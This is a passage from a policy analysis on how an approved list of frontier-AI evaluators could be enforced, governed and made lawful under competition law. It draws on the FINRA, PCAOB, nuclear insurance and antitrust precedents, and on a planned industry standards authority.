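Governments and large companies could choose to buy AI services only from developers that complied with the agreement. If this added 3 to a member's earnings each period in the model, *R* would rise to 13 and *T* to 17, because a secret evader would also keep its contracts until it was caught. The gain from evading would still be 4, but a member would lose 7 per period if the agreement collapsed, instead of 4. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the lowest δ at which compliance pays would fall from 0.80 to 0.70. If the contracts added only 0.5, it would fall only to 0.78.

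Purchasing rules work best where the buyers make up a large part of the market and are willing to enforce them. A ministry that has built its systems around one developer's model will find it hard to switch after a breach, and an army may want the most capable model even if the list excludes it. Buyers could prepare by keeping a second supplier and by writing the consequences of a breach into contracts, for example a price cut, then termination if the developer doesn't fix the problem within 90 days. Purchasing rules could also reach open-weight models through the companies that host them for customers. Private buyers that agreed among themselves to boycott a developer would have to consider competition law.

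Insurance has worked for nuclear power partly because the operators share the cost of a very large accident. Six AI developers could form a similar pool. If one of them caused $6 billion of damage and all six paid equally, each would owe $1 billion, so each would have a reason to care how well the others tested their models. But the developer at fault would pay only a sixth of the damage, which would weaken its own reason to be careful. The pool would therefore have to charge more to developers with worse evaluations, as the nuclear insurer does with INPO's ratings.

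A careful developer might not want to join an insurance pool and share a careless rival's losses, and a rich one might prefer to go uninsured. A pool would probably attract the right members only if the law required developers to be insured. Insurers could then refuse to cover a developer that no approved evaluator had examined. Without such a law, a developer could decline to buy an expensive policy.

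### When the law makes membership compulsory

A government could require every frontier developer to join. American stockbrokers that deal with the public, for example, generally have to belong to their industry's self-regulatory organisation. Compulsory membership would stop the least careful developers from staying outside. A developer that lost its membership would also lose the right to sell its models in that country, a far greater loss than bad publicity or a forfeited deposit.

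If the law required developers to join, they could also no longer leave in protest or set up a better list when the agreed one admitted weak evaluators or kept out good ones. Legislators would have to decide which companies count as frontier developers and update the definition as the technology changed. A national law could stop a foreign company from selling a model locally, but could do little about an open-weight model that people download from abroad.

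A milder law would require the examination but let developers choose between joining the agreement and submitting to equivalent testing by a government institute at their own expense. Meta could then stay out of a body it distrusts but would still face scrutiny. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which looks for lessons in aviation and nuclear power, argues that voluntary schemes can draw on developers' expertise without burdening them too much. The nuclear example best supports this argument for schemes backed by a regulator that can step in if they fail.

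The American government would need more capacity to play that part. The NRC could send its own inspectors to a plant and order it to shut down. CAISI has a small budget and no comparable power over AI developers. If Congress gave a regulator the power to examine any developer that stayed outside the agreement, left it or broke it, many developers would probably prefer to join while they could still help write the rules.

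## Who governs the list, and what would make its decisions legitimate

The body that keeps the list would write the admission criteria, plant the flaws that applicants must find, draw evaluators by lot, collect the levy and announce when a developer has broken its promise. A small evaluator could lose most of its work if it were rejected, and a badly written criterion could favour one developer over another. People who lose out are more likely to accept these decisions if they think the body is entitled to make them.

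### Four tests of legitimacy

Four questions cover most of what matters for the body's legitimacy, and an outsider could answer them from its charter and records.

1. Who has a vote? This includes who appoints the voters, who can dismiss them and who sets their budget.
2. Are decisions and reasons public? A journalist should be able to find out who was rejected and why, and which board members stood aside because of a conflict of interest.
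3. Can those who are excluded or affected appeal to someone independent? A rejected evaluator has the most obvious need, but a hospital that relied on a bad report also has a complaint.
4. Do the results hold up under outside checking? If a university team gave the listed evaluators a new set of planted flaws, they should find about as many as they did in the admission test.

A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. An elected government could run a licensing office that never explained its decisions. A few expert scientists whom nobody appointed could keep an excellent list without hearing any appeals. Fair procedures don't make up for poor results, because the public gains little when an open, democratic process approves evaluators who miss serious flaws.

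### The standards authority that three developers are planning

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. He gave up that role in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

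Under his plan, the federal government would oversee the body and developers would provide most of its money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he did not say how many seats each group would have. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. It would then test those models, with help from outside auditors, for dangers such as signs of deception or the ability to help with cyberattacks.

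Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Thirty days is long enough for the 20 working days that SecureBio's standard often calls for, but "up to 30 days" would also allow a developer to submit a model only four days before release.

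Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote that month for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The SEC, the securities regulator, would have overseen the new body. According to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

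The federal version then stalled. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. The fullest summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says the White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. It says officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

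OpenAI confirmed part of this on 15 September, saying it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI said so publicly |
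| They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed sources |
| They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It would certify outside auditors, support testing before release and set rules for reporting incidents | Unnamed sources, through summaries of the original report |
| It formally launched in early October | One news aggregator; unconfirmed as of 4 December |
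| Its board, its members, its enforcement powers and whether it would test models itself | Undecided or undisclosed |

By certifying auditors, the authority would maintain an approved list, or something very close to one. But nobody has reported that members would have to use them. Without that requirement, developers could ignore its accreditation scheme.

Membership is also unsettled. According to 李, the organisers don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached certain thresholds. The authority would set those thresholds, so its founders might end up deciding which of their competitors have to be examined.

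Some of the candidates the working group has discussed for senior posts show how hard independence will be to achieve. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know a great deal about testing dangerous models, but METR would probably want a place on the list, and the foundation's board has a safety committee that receives evaluators' findings about OpenAI. The organisers had not yet approached everyone under discussion, so both may end up without a role. If they do take one, they should at least stand aside from decisions about those organisations.

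Timing may cause another conflict. The signatories of the White House Accord, including all three founders, are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If the authority opens in early 2027, one of its first decisions could be whether the auditors its founders have just hired are good enough.

### How the brokerage regulator gets its force

The planned authority's stated model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Public members of FINRA's board must outnumber industry members. But FINRA gets most of its power from federal law.

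Most brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which writes rules for them. The SEC generally has to approve a rule before it takes effect. FINRA's examiners inspect the brokers' records. If a broker breaks the rules, FINRA can fine it or expel it, and a broker that loses its membership usually has to leave the business. The broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

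A private AI authority would have none of this backing. If it expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could keep selling its models. The authority could collect a fine only if the developer had agreed in advance to pay, which is why the Bangladesh Accord's arbitration clause was so useful. An executive order could have given the authority a federal supervisor and some prestige, but making membership compulsory would probably have required an act of Congress.

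The SEC did not always supervise self-regulators like FINRA so closely. In the 1930s it held mostly reserve powers over them, according to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The SEC's chairman at the time, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After the self-regulators fell short, Congress in 1975 required SEC approval or review for many more of their rules and disciplinary decisions.

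A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. It found, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Constitution generally requires public officials to keep the final say when a private body uses the government's power to coerce people.

The Cato Institute concludes from this that a private regulator with little supervision is unaccountable, but that the approvals and appeals that make it accountable also make it slow, when speed was the main reason for having one. Delay is a serious problem when a body can stop a model from being released, since a few weeks can matter a lot to a developer. It is less serious when a body admits evaluators, because a rejected evaluator can wait three months for a proper hearing without holding up anyone's release, as long as the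 list has enough others.

### The board that inspects auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a closer model than FINRA for most of a list keeper's work, because it regulates auditors rather than the companies they audit. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. At most two of the five may be certified accountants.

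An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their conclusions. If a firm's work is bad enough, the PCAOB can fine it or cancel its registration. Most of the PCAOB's funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company that dislikes an inspection report cannot respond by withholding money.

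In 2022, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower. But these firms were registered and had been through inspections for nearly two decades, and an investor could have learned little about the quality of a particular audit from a firm's certificate alone.

The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but investors may rely on an auditor for a year without knowing about its weaknesses. A shorter period would be better for AI evaluators, since a developer might release several models in a year.

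The PCAOB, which inspects US auditors, has had integrity problems of its own. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. A body that tests AI evaluators by planting secret flaws for them to find would face the same danger, because a leaked list would let a weak evaluator pass. It should therefore make its examiners wait at least a year before joining an evaluator they have tested.

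Brundage and colleagues have raised the idea of an "auditor of auditors" for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers of AI systems to account, and discussed an oversight board that could accredit auditors and help them get access.

An approved list could let developers dismiss findings from anyone not on it. Many well-known findings about biased or faulty algorithms came from academics and journalists whom no company had hired. The agreement should therefore let anyone submit evidence of a serious flaw and require the assigned evaluator to examine credible reports and publish a response.

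### Four ways to govern the list

Four kinds of body could govern a list: a board of developers only, a board of developers and others, a private body whose rules a government approves, or a public agency that issues licences. The Standards Authority might have either of the first two. FINRA and the PCAOB are private bodies with government-approved rules. The FRONTIER Act would use public licensing, and under SB 813 a California state agency will designate evaluators.

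| Design | Who has a vote | Public decisions and reasons | Appeals | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of developers | The companies under examination | If the developers agree to it | To a panel the developers appoint | With the developers' consent |
| Mixed board | Developers, independent experts and public-interest groups | If the charter requires it | To outside arbitrators, by contract | If the charter guarantees access |
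| Private body, government-approved rules | A mixed or independent board, with an agency above it | Rules open to public comment; some case files secret | To the agency, then the courts | The agency can inspect the body |
| Public licensing agency | Officials who answer to elected politicians | Usually required by law, with exceptions for security | To the courts | Legislators and official auditors |

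A board of developers is the weakest option on every question of legitimacy, although it could choose to publish its reasons and submit to outside checks. A mixed board can do much better, but how many seats independent members hold matters more than whether the board includes a few of them.

Suppose a nine-member board decides by simple majority. The developers' members all vote for a weaker admission test. Each independent member has some chance of siding with them, regardless of how the other independent members vote.

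| Seats for developers | Developers win if each independent member sides with them 10% of the time | 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 41% | 76% |
| 3 of 9 | 11% | 47% |
| 2 of 9 | 3% | 24% |

With four seats, the developers need only one of the five independent members to agree with them, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A board with an independent majority of five to four could therefore give developers what they want quite often. If the rules required a two-thirds majority, or six votes, the four developers could also block any improvement alone.

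The right-hand column shows what can happen if independent members grow closer to the industry. Nguyen and colleagues call this problem at FINRA "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board pays less attention to the public's priorities. Fixed terms and a ban on taking money from developers would slow the drift, but two seats would still be safer than four.

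Nguyen and colleagues don't think the make-up of a board is enough. They would put three jobs in separate organisations, each with its own funding. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, and developers would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering group could maintain. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

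The admission criteria for a list are a standard of this kind, so developers should not pay for writing them. Writing them is fairly cheap, and a few foundations or governments could cover a sum like the one California expected to spend on its register of auditors. The levy on developers could still pay for the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single contract covering both several years' funding and access to models, including those used only inside the company, so that a developer could not quietly stop providing either.

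One proposal would give allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the start on the board that governs the list. A British or Korean official would have little reason to trust an American list that no foreigner had helped write. More seats could slow the board down, though, and some groups might use theirs to pursue other disputes about AI. The board could limit these problems by giving the new members a full vote on admission rules while leaving the scoring of applicants to technical staff.

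The Cato Institute would divide the work by risk. A private body for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks might answer to the health department, with CAISI setting minimum standards for all such bodies. This suits a list that already approves evaluators for particular risks. It works less well for loss of control, which no agency obviously covers, and a developer might try to get a problem assigned to the most lenient body.

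### Regulatory markets

Another proposal, which legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark call a regulatory market, would leave much more of the rule-writing to private organisations. It would work in four steps.

1. A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident.
2. Private regulators design their own ways of achieving those results and apply to the government for a licence.
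3. The law requires each company to choose and pay a licensed regulator, and to follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws licences from regulators that don't achieve them.

Governments would not need to understand every new testing method, and private regulators would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ones. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers come fairly close to this, though the bill has federal regulators write minimum requirements for the verifiers' work.

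The plan depends on the government being able to measure results. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes and use them to compare the companies that different regulators supervise. But after ten years without a catastrophe, a government would still know very little about which regulator was best at preventing one. Hadfield and Clark's market would then have a weakness similar to the one in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors and the regulator could not easily see who was lying.

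In the meantime, the government could plant flaws and measure how many each evaluator finds. It could also assign evaluators by lottery instead of letting companies choose them, and give a larger share of the assignments to those that found more of the flaws. Evaluators would still compete to improve their methods, but they would gain work by being accurate instead of by pleasing developers. However, developers would lose an advantage of the original plan, which let them pick a regulator whose methods suited their products.

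### The case for letting the industry run it

Developers know the most about how their models work and fail. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. A board without developers might demand a technically meaningless test, or fail to notice that a new kind of model has made an old test useless.

Companies can also move quickly. Three of them could sign a charter in a month, while California's agency has until January 2028 to write its rules for designating evaluators. Illinois's yearly audits also begin in 2028, according to Tam's legal summary, *United States*. As of that summary, in late November 2026, no federal bill on frontier AI safety had become law.

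The November elections made a federal law more likely, but still not very likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably possible, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill's rules.

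Senator Maria Cantwell's framework gives an idea of what Democrats might propose. A government standards agency would write the rules, and independent auditors would check that a developer met them before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She may now return as chair of the Senate committee responsible for technology. Other countries could act sooner. In November, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia had not published draft legislation or a starting date.

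Supporters of industry control are therefore right that the world may have either a private list or none in 2027. That is a reason to start with a private body, but not to give developers most of the votes. A board can get developers' expertise by asking them for advice or borrowing their engineers. Seven independent members also wouldn't take much longer than seven developers to approve a list of a dozen evaluators.

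### The case against it

If a board of developers governed the list, the companies being examined would choose their examiners. An easier admission test for evaluators would save each developer time and embarrassment. Even with no intention of deceiving the public, the developers could all agree to weaken the test by judging each demanding requirement a little impractical.

Supporters can reply that fear of a shared disaster would keep developers strict, as it did the nuclear operators in INPO. But a regulator backed INPO. Without one, that fear would have to outweigh the daily burden of strict tests, and in the chemical industry it did not outweigh the burden of controlling pollution.

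Developers may also hold their competitors to stricter standards than themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, as Cohere competes with those companies, but the danger could still be real. A rule that every evaluation must cost at least $600,000, for instance, would barely affect Google but could keep out a small rival. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports a similar warning from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs America's Federal Trade Commission, that developers which sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules could look as if they were "moat digging".

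The three companies' strongest defense is that they are acting while their critics are not, and that there would be no plan if they had waited for Meta, Nvidia and the White House to agree. This is fair, and outsiders should judge the authority by its charter when it appears instead of assuming the worst. But the founders could answer much of the criticism now by publishing a draft charter and giving most of the seats to people they neither employ nor fund.

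### Political pressure on a public body

Public control is also risky because a government can pressure an agency to approve a friendly company's evaluator or reject one whose findings are inconvenient. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House adds to the concern. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

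*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". CAISI has no formal power to block a release, so any such pressure would have to be informal. If the claim is right, the government already makes decisions that fail three of the four tests, because nobody can read the reasons for the decisions, appeal them or check the results.

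The PCAOB shows that a private body under government supervision is also exposed to political pressure. The SEC replaced the whole board around the start of 2018, dismissed its chair in 2021 and asked another to resign in 2025, each time after a new president took office. In 2025 the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the proposal. Elected officials are entitled to change policy, and some of these changes may have been improvements. But an inspector who could lose her job after the next election may hesitate to criticise a firm with political connections.

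The government could not dismiss the board members of a fully private authority, but it could still pressure the authority through the developers that founded it. Those developers sell to federal agencies and need permits for data centres, so a president could threaten them. Independent board members with their own funding would be harder to pressure this way than the developers' executives.

Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. Some findings about cyberattacks or weapons have to be classified, but officials could also classify a report because it embarrassed them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest fixing three levels of disclosure at the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The keeper of the list could then publish how many reports it had classified and which evaluators wrote them, without publishing the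 reports themselves.

### A private board that could come under public supervision

The best design available in early 2027 is probably a mixed board that a government could later supervise. Two of its nine members would come from developers. The others would include experts in testing, representatives of public-interest groups and at least one person from outside the United States. All nine would vote on general rules, but the two from developers would take no part in decisions about particular evaluators, because a developer could use its vote to punish an evaluator that had criticised it.

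The founders should not choose the seven independent members alone. Nguyen and colleagues say that the industry cannot supply its own neutral convener, and suggest that a small coalition of research, measurement and civil-society organisations draft the plan with developers and the government. The companies can clearly be brought together. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended King Charles's launch of a set of principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. The National reported that those principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. However, a similar gathering could agree on who appoints the first board.

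The charter should require the board to publish every admission decision with its reasons, and should send appeals to outside arbitrators for a binding ruling. Once a year, a university or government institute with no seat on the board should test a sample of listed evaluators and publish the results without needing permission. If the evaluators did much worse than in their admission tests, the board would have to explain why and retest all of them.

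It should also specify what happens if a legislature passes a law in this area. The board would submit its rules to the new regulator within six months, and hand over the power to remove evaluators if the law made the list compulsory. Developers should promise in writing at the start not to cite the private list as a reason not to legislate. They could still break that promise, but legislators could quote it in response.

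## When competition law allows an exclusive list

Developers that share an approved list promise one another not to rely on evaluators outside it. A court might see this as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone or to deal only on certain terms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Neither law has a general exception for agreements made for safety reasons.

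Suppose six developers adopt a list, and a small firm that tests models for cyberattack risks fails the admission test. Before the agreement, it could offer its services to each developer separately. Now all six turn it away, and nobody else needs tests of unreleased frontier models. The firm could sue the developers and the body that keeps the list. In the United States, a plaintiff that wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its losses plus its legal costs, so a $2 million loss would lead to $6 million in damages. A frontier developer could easily pay that amount, but a non-profit that keeps the list might go bankrupt.

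### Two ways to judge a boycott

American courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

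Courts can judge a boycott under either the per se rule or the rule of reason. In a 1986 case about dentists who jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, the Supreme Court said that courts had mostly reserved the per se rule for powerful firms that cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. Developers that reject a weak evaluator are not trying to hurt a rival developer, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. A court would be more likely to apply the per se rule if evaluators already on the list helped decide which of their own competitors to admit.

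The dentists lost under the rule of reason anyway, although they said they were protecting patients from insurers' mistakes. Engineers had lost a similar case in 1978. Their professional society had banned competitive bidding on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that, even where a product can kill people, defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

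This is a problem for an approved list, because a common argument for one is that evaluators who compete for developers' business will become lenient. A judge might see that as the same argument the engineers made. Developers would do better to argue that the list gives customers, such as hospitals and insurers, evaluations they want and cannot get now, ones they can trust and compare across developers.

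### Seals, expulsions and packed meetings

Radiant Burners made a gas heater for houses that twice failed the American Gas Association's tests for its seal of approval. The company sued, claiming that the association used no objective standards, that makers of competing heaters influenced the tests, and that gas utilities refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the claims were true. It treated the alleged conspiracy as illegal per se.

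The seal would have done much less damage if customers could have bought the heater without it. The utilities' refusal to supply gas for unapproved heaters made approval a condition of doing business. A promise by AI developers to use only listed evaluators would do the same to evaluators by making a place on the list a condition of getting work.

Courts have since become more tolerant. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that they now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. Part of the change came in 1985 with *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. A purchasing cooperative owned by about 100 office supply shops had expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because such cooperatives can lower their members' costs and need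 some rules, and because Pacific could still buy from this one as a non-member. The lack of a hearing did not change the result.

However, the Court said the per se rule could still apply where a cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something businesses need to compete. Frontier developers acting together would probably have both. They buy most of the testing of unreleased frontier models, and nobody can do that testing without their permission. Developers who adopt a shared list therefore cannot count on the lenient treatment the stationers received, and they should give excluded evaluators an explanation and a hearing, which the stationers failed to provide.

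A list with fair rules has a good chance of passing the test in *Eliason*, which Hovenkamp calls the leading decision on how standards bodies must behave. A manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation after failing to win its approval. The appeals court required the manufacturer to show either that the foundation had discriminated against it in favour of competitors or that the whole scheme was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable", and the manufacturer could not show either.

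Fair written rules don't help if people with a financial interest can take over the process. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that most American states and many cities have adopted. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members, paid for them to attend the annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected one steel conduit maker's defence that it had only been lobbying governments, which competition law generally allows. The Court described a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". It accepted such agreements partly because expert judgement and fair procedures can keep members with a financial interest from controlling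 them.

A body can also be liable for something it never voted on. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and an executive at Hydrolevel's main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting the devices were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, because the volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority.

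The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same risk if engineers on loan from developers answered questions about who qualifies as an evaluator. At least two people with no ties to the developers or to competing evaluators should approve each answer, and the authority should publish it.

### A law that protects the body but not its members

Congress responded to fears about such lawsuits with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying standards body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of three times as much.

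To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary standards by consensus, and its procedures must be open, balance the interests involved, and provide due process and appeals. A body that let three founding developers write the admission rules in private would probably not qualify, but one with a mixed board, public drafts and an independent appeal panel might.

Running the approved list could count as protected work, because the Act covers using a standard in "conformity assessment", which means checking whether something meets the standard. Here the standard would describe a competent evaluator, and the body would check applicants against it. But the Act doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, or exchanges of sensitive business information that the standards work doesn't require.

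The Act's definition of a standards body also excludes the body's participating companies. If developers agreed to hire only from the list, a rejected evaluator could still seek triple damages from each of them. The Act would help a small non-profit that keeps the list, but it would do very little for the developers whose agreement gives the list its force.

### Cranes and ships in Europe

The closest European precedent comes from the Dutch crane-hire business, where firms that run short often rent extra cranes from competitors. An industry foundation called SCK certified firms for quality and safety, and forbade certified firms to rent cranes from firms without its certificate. A related trade association, FNK, required its members to charge "reasonable" rates and published recommended prices. The European Commission found that both had broken competition law, and in 1997 the EU's Court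 of First Instance upheld its main findings in *SCK and FNK v Commission*.

SCK argued that the ban guaranteed customers a safe crane. The Commission accepted that a hiring ban tied to certification might not restrict competition if the scheme was completely open, independent and transparent, and recognised equivalent guarantees from other systems. SCK's scheme did not recognise them, so a firm that could prove its cranes were safe in some other way, for example a foreign firm that met its own country's rules, still could not rent them to SCK's members. The Court agreed that openness and recognition of equivalents were the right criteria.

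An AI agreement with a strict hiring rule would look much like SCK's. It would be easier to defend in one respect. Dutch law already required safety checks on cranes, so SCK's private certificate added little, whereas most evaluators of frontier AI face no comparable public inspection.

Ship classification shows how to open up a list that has become too closed. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them, and a ship without a recognised certificate has trouble getting insurance. In 2009 the members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) covered more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. The Commission was concerned that IACS might be keeping other societies out of the association, out of its technical working groups and away from the background documents to its standards. It made no finding that IACS had broken the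 law. Instead, it made the association's promises legally binding:

1. IACS would publish objective membership criteria and apply them in the same way to every applicant.
2. Societies outside IACS could take part in its technical working groups.
3. They would get its technical standards and the background documents at the same time and in the same way as members.
4. An independent appeals board would settle disputes about membership and access.

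Societies from India, Croatia and Poland joined in 2010 and 2011. They might have qualified without the Commission's intervention, but the association clearly could admit more members and still function. An AI list should copy the second and third promises, not just the more obvious ones. An evaluator that cannot see or comment on changes to the admission standard will always be less well prepared than those already on the list.

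The Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, from 2023, treat the conditions for getting a quality mark as a kind of standard. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and outsiders can get access to it on fair terms. A duty to use listed evaluators would fall outside this safe harbour because it is compulsory for those who sign. It could still be legal, but the developers would need to show that its benefits outweigh the harm and that a milder rule could not achieve the same benefits.

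The guidelines also warn that giving certain bodies the exclusive right to test compliance with a standard may restrict competition. They allow exclusivity for a limited period, for example to let a tester recover large start-up costs, with safeguards such as reasonable fees. A list that starts with only one or two evaluators for some risks should therefore set a deadline for reopening applications and reviewing whether it still needs to be exclusive.

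### Features that lower the risk

These cases and guidelines point to six features that would make an AI list easier to defend.

| Feature | Main precedent | What it would mean for an AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria tied to safety | *Radiant Burners*, IACS | Test whether applicants can find flaws; set no minimum size or fee |
| Equal application | *Eliason*, IACS | Retest existing members as strictly as newcomers |
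| Recognition of equivalent evaluators | *SCK and FNK* | Accept evaluators that passed a comparable test elsewhere |
| Reasons and appeal | IACS, the 2004 Act | Explain each rejection and let outsiders review it |
| No exchange of prices or release plans | The 2004 Act | Keep each developer's schedule and budget from its rivals |
| No collective setting of fees | *SCK and FNK* | Let each evaluator set its own price |

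A weak evaluator could meet all six procedural requirements and still fail the test, so the list can treat evaluators fairly without lowering its standards. Recognition of equivalents is the feature most open to abuse, because a developer could sponsor an easy foreign scheme and call it equivalent. The planted-flaw test proposed for rival lists would guard against this.

### Three ways to word the promise

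The wording of the developers' promise matters as much as the admission rules. Developers could promise to use only listed evaluators, to use at least one listed evaluator, or to disclose whether their evaluator is listed.

| Promise | What a developer may still do | Risk under competition law | Effect on evaluator shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use only listed evaluators" | Choose among those on the list | High | Excludes all unlisted evaluators, good or bad |
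| "Use at least one listed evaluator" | Hire anyone else for extra work | Moderate, and lower if admission is fair | Every model gets at least one examination that counts |
| "Disclose whether the evaluator is listed" | Hire anyone | Low | Depends on whether customers care |

The first promise is difficult to justify. A developer that had already hired a listed biology evaluator could not also ask an unlisted university team for a second opinion, even though that could only add information. A plaintiff would easily find a less restrictive rule that protected the public equally well. The ban would also keep out newcomers with unusual methods, who might find flaws that every listed evaluator misses.

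Under the second promise, unlisted evaluators keep a market, though perhaps a small one. In the earlier example, six developers need 96 evaluations a year. If they hired a second evaluator for a quarter of these, that would add 24 jobs, and those 24 of the 120 total (20%) would be open to any evaluator. If they never hired a second evaluator, unlisted evaluators would get no work, and the second promise would have nearly the same effect as the first. A court would look at the promise's effect in practice as well as its wording, so trial places for new evaluators and a quick way to apply would help the developers' case.

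The third promise leaves each developer free to decide, as a voluntary seal would. Its weakness is that a developer could hire the most lenient evaluator available and admit in a footnote that the evaluator is unlisted. Customers could still react, but if large customers agreed among themselves to buy only from developers with listed evaluators, they would be organising a boycott of their own. A government that set such a rule for its own purchases would usually face less legal risk.

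The second promise, which the model duty already uses, is the best of the three for an industry agreement. Developers whose lawyers consider even this too risky could start with disclosure and adopt the stronger promise once the list has an independent board and a record of fair admissions.

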